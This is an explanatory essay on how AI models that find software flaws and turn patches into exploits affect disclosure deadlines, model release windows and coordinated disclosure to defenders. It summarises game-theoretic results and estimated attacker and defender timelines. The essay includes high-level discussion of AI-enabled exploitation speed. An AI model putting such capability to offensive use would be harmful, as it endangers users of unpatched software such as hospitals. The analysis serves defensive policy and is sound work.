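*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes three conditions under which a disclosure deadline protects users: attackers don't already know of the flaw, the maintainer can patch it before anyone else finds it, and users can install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI models make all three conditions harder to meet, because many people can run the same model on the same code and because models can turn patches into exploits within hours.

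In the invented example, suppose AI made independent discovery so common that a private flaw cost users $50,000 a day instead of $10,000. Keeping the flaw private for 30 days would then save them $1.5 million compared with instant publication, down from $2.7 million. A deadline would still be worthwhile, but each day of secrecy would protect users less, which favours a shorter deadline if maintainers can fix flaws in time.

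The public record shows less change than this argument might suggest. In *SoK*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which implies only about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. They also examined more than 300,000 published vulnerability records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and finders reported severe flaws at least a decade old several times as often as before. But neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably.

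This seems at odds with the Cloud Security Alliance's figures on how quickly usable exploits now follow disclosure. However, attackers had been getting faster well before 2026, and a usable exploit does not always lead to an attack. Records of attacks are also incomplete and late, because victims must first notice and report them. The findings of Lbath and colleagues are therefore a reason to keep deadlines for now, but they are not proof that the old deadlines still suit the newest models.

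The case for openness is also arguably stronger when flaws take little effort to find. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) models a software company that discloses a flaw by releasing an update, users who decide whether installing it is worth the trouble, and a hacker who chooses how to attack them. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. Such a hacker learns little from an update that he could not have found himself, whereas a hacker who finds searching difficult learns of a flaw he can use against everyone who hasn't installed the update.

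Landolt and colleagues start from this result but reach a different conclusion. They argue that if searching for flaws with AI takes almost no effort, attackers will find them no matter when maintainers publish. Defenders would then need access to a better model to get a head start, because the timing of disclosure would no longer give them one.

### A game about when to release a model

Landolt and colleagues use a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker to work out how long that head start should last. The developer moves first and chooses a *release window* of W weeks, during which the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. After that, both have the new one. If W is zero, both get it immediately. The developer can also choose an embargo, under which neither gets it.

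The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds, each taking one action per round on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which it can then use every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it without having found the flaw first.

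Most actions have a weekly chance of success that depends on the task and the player's AI model, and a player who fails can try again the following week. Releasing a finished patch always works, but users take nine weeks to install it, based on Edgescan's average of 63 days, at a steady rate of about 11% a week. An attack does one unit of damage a week when no users have the patch, and less as more of them install it.

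The researchers solve this contest backwards. In the last week neither player has a future to consider, so they can calculate the best choice for each in every possible situation. Knowing the value of each of those situations, they do the same for the week before, and so on back to the start. The result is the damage to expect from any given window. The developer then chooses the W that gives the highest value of

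U(W) = u(W) − cW

where u(W) is the defender's *welfare*, a negative number that counts the damage and the cost of the defender's work, and c is what the developer loses for each week it withholds the model from the attacker. Under an embargo, the developer pays this cost for all 48 weeks.

Giving both sides better models does not help the defender much in this game. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. Both players speed up, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete and users don't install patches any faster.

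A release window helps more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with the attacker and defender competing over two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. With c set at 0.05, the developer loses 1.2 from the delay, leaving a net gain of 2.28. An embargo does worse than the window because it holds back both the defender and the attacker.

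### The race in weeks

The core of the result is a race that needs only simple arithmetic. If an action has a 31% chance of success each week, it takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. Landolt and colleagues estimate these weekly chances:

| Task | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
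| test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

to have a working exploit, and a defender with the same model needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

to release a patch. The final 1 is the week in which the defender releases it. With Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 11.7 weeks and the defender about 13.2.

During the window, a defender with Mythos Preview takes 10.2 weeks and an attacker with Opus 4.6 takes 11.7, so the defender is ahead by a week and a half. Landolt and colleagues make only this comparison, because their game has a single defender who always gets the new model first. Their work does not cover a second defender without early access, but at their rates, a software company outside Project Glasswing with only Opus 4.6 would need 13.2 weeks and lose to the attacker by about a week and a half.

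These are averages, and luck matters a great deal in a race like this. The last column below, also calculated from their rates, gives the chance that the defender releases the patch before the attacker has an exploit, assuming there is one flaw and both players start at the same time.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Defender's average | Attacker's average | Chance that the defender is first |
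|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 25% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | 49% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | 38% |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 13.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 16% |

Early access roughly doubles the defender's chance of winning the race, from 25% to 49%, which is still only about even. A company without access has a 38% chance during the window. This is worse than a partner's chance but better than if everyone got Mythos Preview at once, because attackers don't have the model during the window either. The company is most at risk after the window closes, if attackers switch to the new model immediately and the company takes months to approve and pay for it. A published warning could help the company arrange approval and payment in advance.

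Hospitals don't write patches, so what matters most to them is how quickly they install them. The game times access to an AI model, not the publication of a report, but the same figures give a rough idea of what a report could add. Count one week of exposure for each week in which the attacker has an exploit and no user has the patch, and proportionately less as users install it. If each side takes exactly its average time, the exposure is:

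| | Users install the patch over nine weeks | Users install it over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets Mythos Preview at once | 7.6 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has it at first | 3.1 weeks | under 0.1 weeks |

If a warning persuaded users to install patches in two weeks instead of nine, it would remove almost as much exposure as early access does. Together, the two would remove nearly all the exposure, because most users would have the patch before the average attacker was ready. No warning is likely to speed up every user that much, and faster-than-average attackers would still do damage. But the calculation suggests that developers should treat private access and public warnings as complementary, because a partner's early patch does little for a hospital that leaves it uninstalled for two months.

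### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances of success rather than measuring them. They asked a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to make the estimates from published test results and system cards. The language model GPT-5.1 played all five roles, so no assessed model judged itself. The researchers used the differences between the five experts' estimates to represent uncertainty, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because the five may share the same model's mistakes.

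Some of the estimates also look slow. The estimated weekly chance of working back from a patch to an exploit with Mythos Preview is 0.29, which implies an average of about three and a half weeks. Anthropic's researchers found that the model could do this within hours for some patches. It failed on others, but a well-funded attacker can make many attempts in a week, while the game allows only one. Defenders can also make many attempts, but they may have to wait for people to test the results.

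No public figures show what withholding a model costs a developer, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of assumed costs and reported results for one of them. The best window gets shorter as the cost rises, but some window beat immediate release throughout the range. The case for having a window is therefore better supported than any particular length. The best length also depends on the number of flaws, falling from 24 weeks with two flaws to 12 with one. The game can't handle more than three flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands.

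The researchers tested the one-flaw version of the game by drawing the success rates at random 150 times from the panel's range. For the step to Mythos Preview, a release window was best in 95% of the draws, and in most of them it lasted between 9 and 15 weeks. They say the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

Several simplifications affect outsiders in particular. The game assumes that everyone has the patch after 63 days, but that is an average repair time, which means many organisations take longer. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. The game's defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real security team can. Because the game has only one developer, no rival can end the window early. A 24-week window starting at the Mythos Preview announcement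 would have lasted until 22 September 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers, and differences between defenders, to later work.

### What happened when some companies had the model first

Project Glasswing provides a partial check on the game because it gave some companies early access to an Anthropic model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had early access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

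Disclosing more flaws did not lead to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure, and afterwards that share fell by about two thirds. This is good evidence against the fear that many more disclosures would mainly help attackers, at least when patches accompany them.

It is weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. In a comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company used to disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14 of them, and it now discloses 2,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the exploited share halves but attacks don't fall. Mosk thinks the companies were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. Those repairs may prevent attacks later, when more attackers have strong models, but his data can't show that yet.

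Early access also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Many companies pay these researchers for each flaw they report, and the researchers did not have Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Some companies without the model therefore got more help from people, but that help is unlikely to reach a clinic's appointment program, which few researchers have heard of and which has no reward for reporting flaws.

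The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the partners, which were among the world's largest software makers, and because Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules had changed around the launch. He also could not observe when users installed the patches, so his results cover the companies' repairs, not the safety of hospitals that use their software.

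### Passing findings through a coordinator

A developer can also tell defenders before it tells the public. In June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts, researchers proposed a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but its reports describe what an AI model can do rather than a flaw in one program.

A developer, hired tester, independent researcher or government evaluator who finds the ability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious it is and pass it to *defenders*, the organisations able to reduce the harm. A hacking ability would go to the cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, and a biological one to health officials. Defenders would check the finding, prepare a response and bring in companies that could help, and the public would hear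 about it later.

People and companies that find safety problems have reasons not to report them. Companies fear that a government office will leak their secrets. Independent researchers may not know whom to contact, and employees may have signed agreements not to talk. A tester could face legal trouble for getting a model to reveal classified information about nuclear weapons. The coordinator would therefore need secure reporting channels, legal protection for people who report, and staff who understand the tests.

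In the proposal's cyber example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer strengthens its protections against theft of the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find flaws in power, water and other systems, and the owners patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

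This plan is reasonable if everyone has a year, but comparable models appeared within weeks or months of Mythos Preview. It would also require CISA to be better staffed than it was when Mythos Preview appeared. Secrecy helps only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Once a model is on general sale, a coordinator can still help defenders respond but can no longer keep the ability from attackers.

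### Who counts as a defender

The procedure helps an outside organisation only if the coordinator regards it as a defender or a defender passes information on to it. The proposal's list of defenders includes government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, cyber defence teams and companies that make DNA, all of which can act on behalf of many others. A hospital that learns of a secret finding can protect only itself, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

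This is a good reason to give the technical details to relatively few organisations, but choosing them by size or connections would leave gaps. A two-person project whose code runs inside thousands of medical devices may be able to prevent more harm than a large bank. A coordinator could first identify who can repair or block the system at risk, then ask whether they can keep a secret. Volunteers might need money and a trusted intermediary to take part.

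Organisations in other countries are in a weaker position, because the coordinator and most of the agencies in the proposal are American. The proposal suggests sharing findings with close intelligence partners and with other governments that might be affected. A hospital in Portugal would then depend on another government deciding to tell Portugal's, and on Portugal's government deciding to tell its hospitals. Governments could also use a new way of breaking into computers for purposes other than defence. For this reason, the proposal recommends that the United States give other countries credible signals that it won't turn such an ability into a weapon.

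Private notice can also become an excuse for never telling the public. Defenders nearly always want more time, and if the coordinator aims to give them as much as possible, nobody has a strong reason to publish. Arora and colleagues found a similar problem with software companies, and a deadline would help here too. The coordinator could send defenders the full report at once and publish a short warning within a set period, such as 30 days, or sooner if a comparable model was about to go on sale. The warning would describe the kind of ability, how certain the evidence was and what organisations should do first, but leave out the method and any unpatched flaws. A hospital's IT manager could then ask for money and start separating old equipment from the network while the maintainers were still writing patches.
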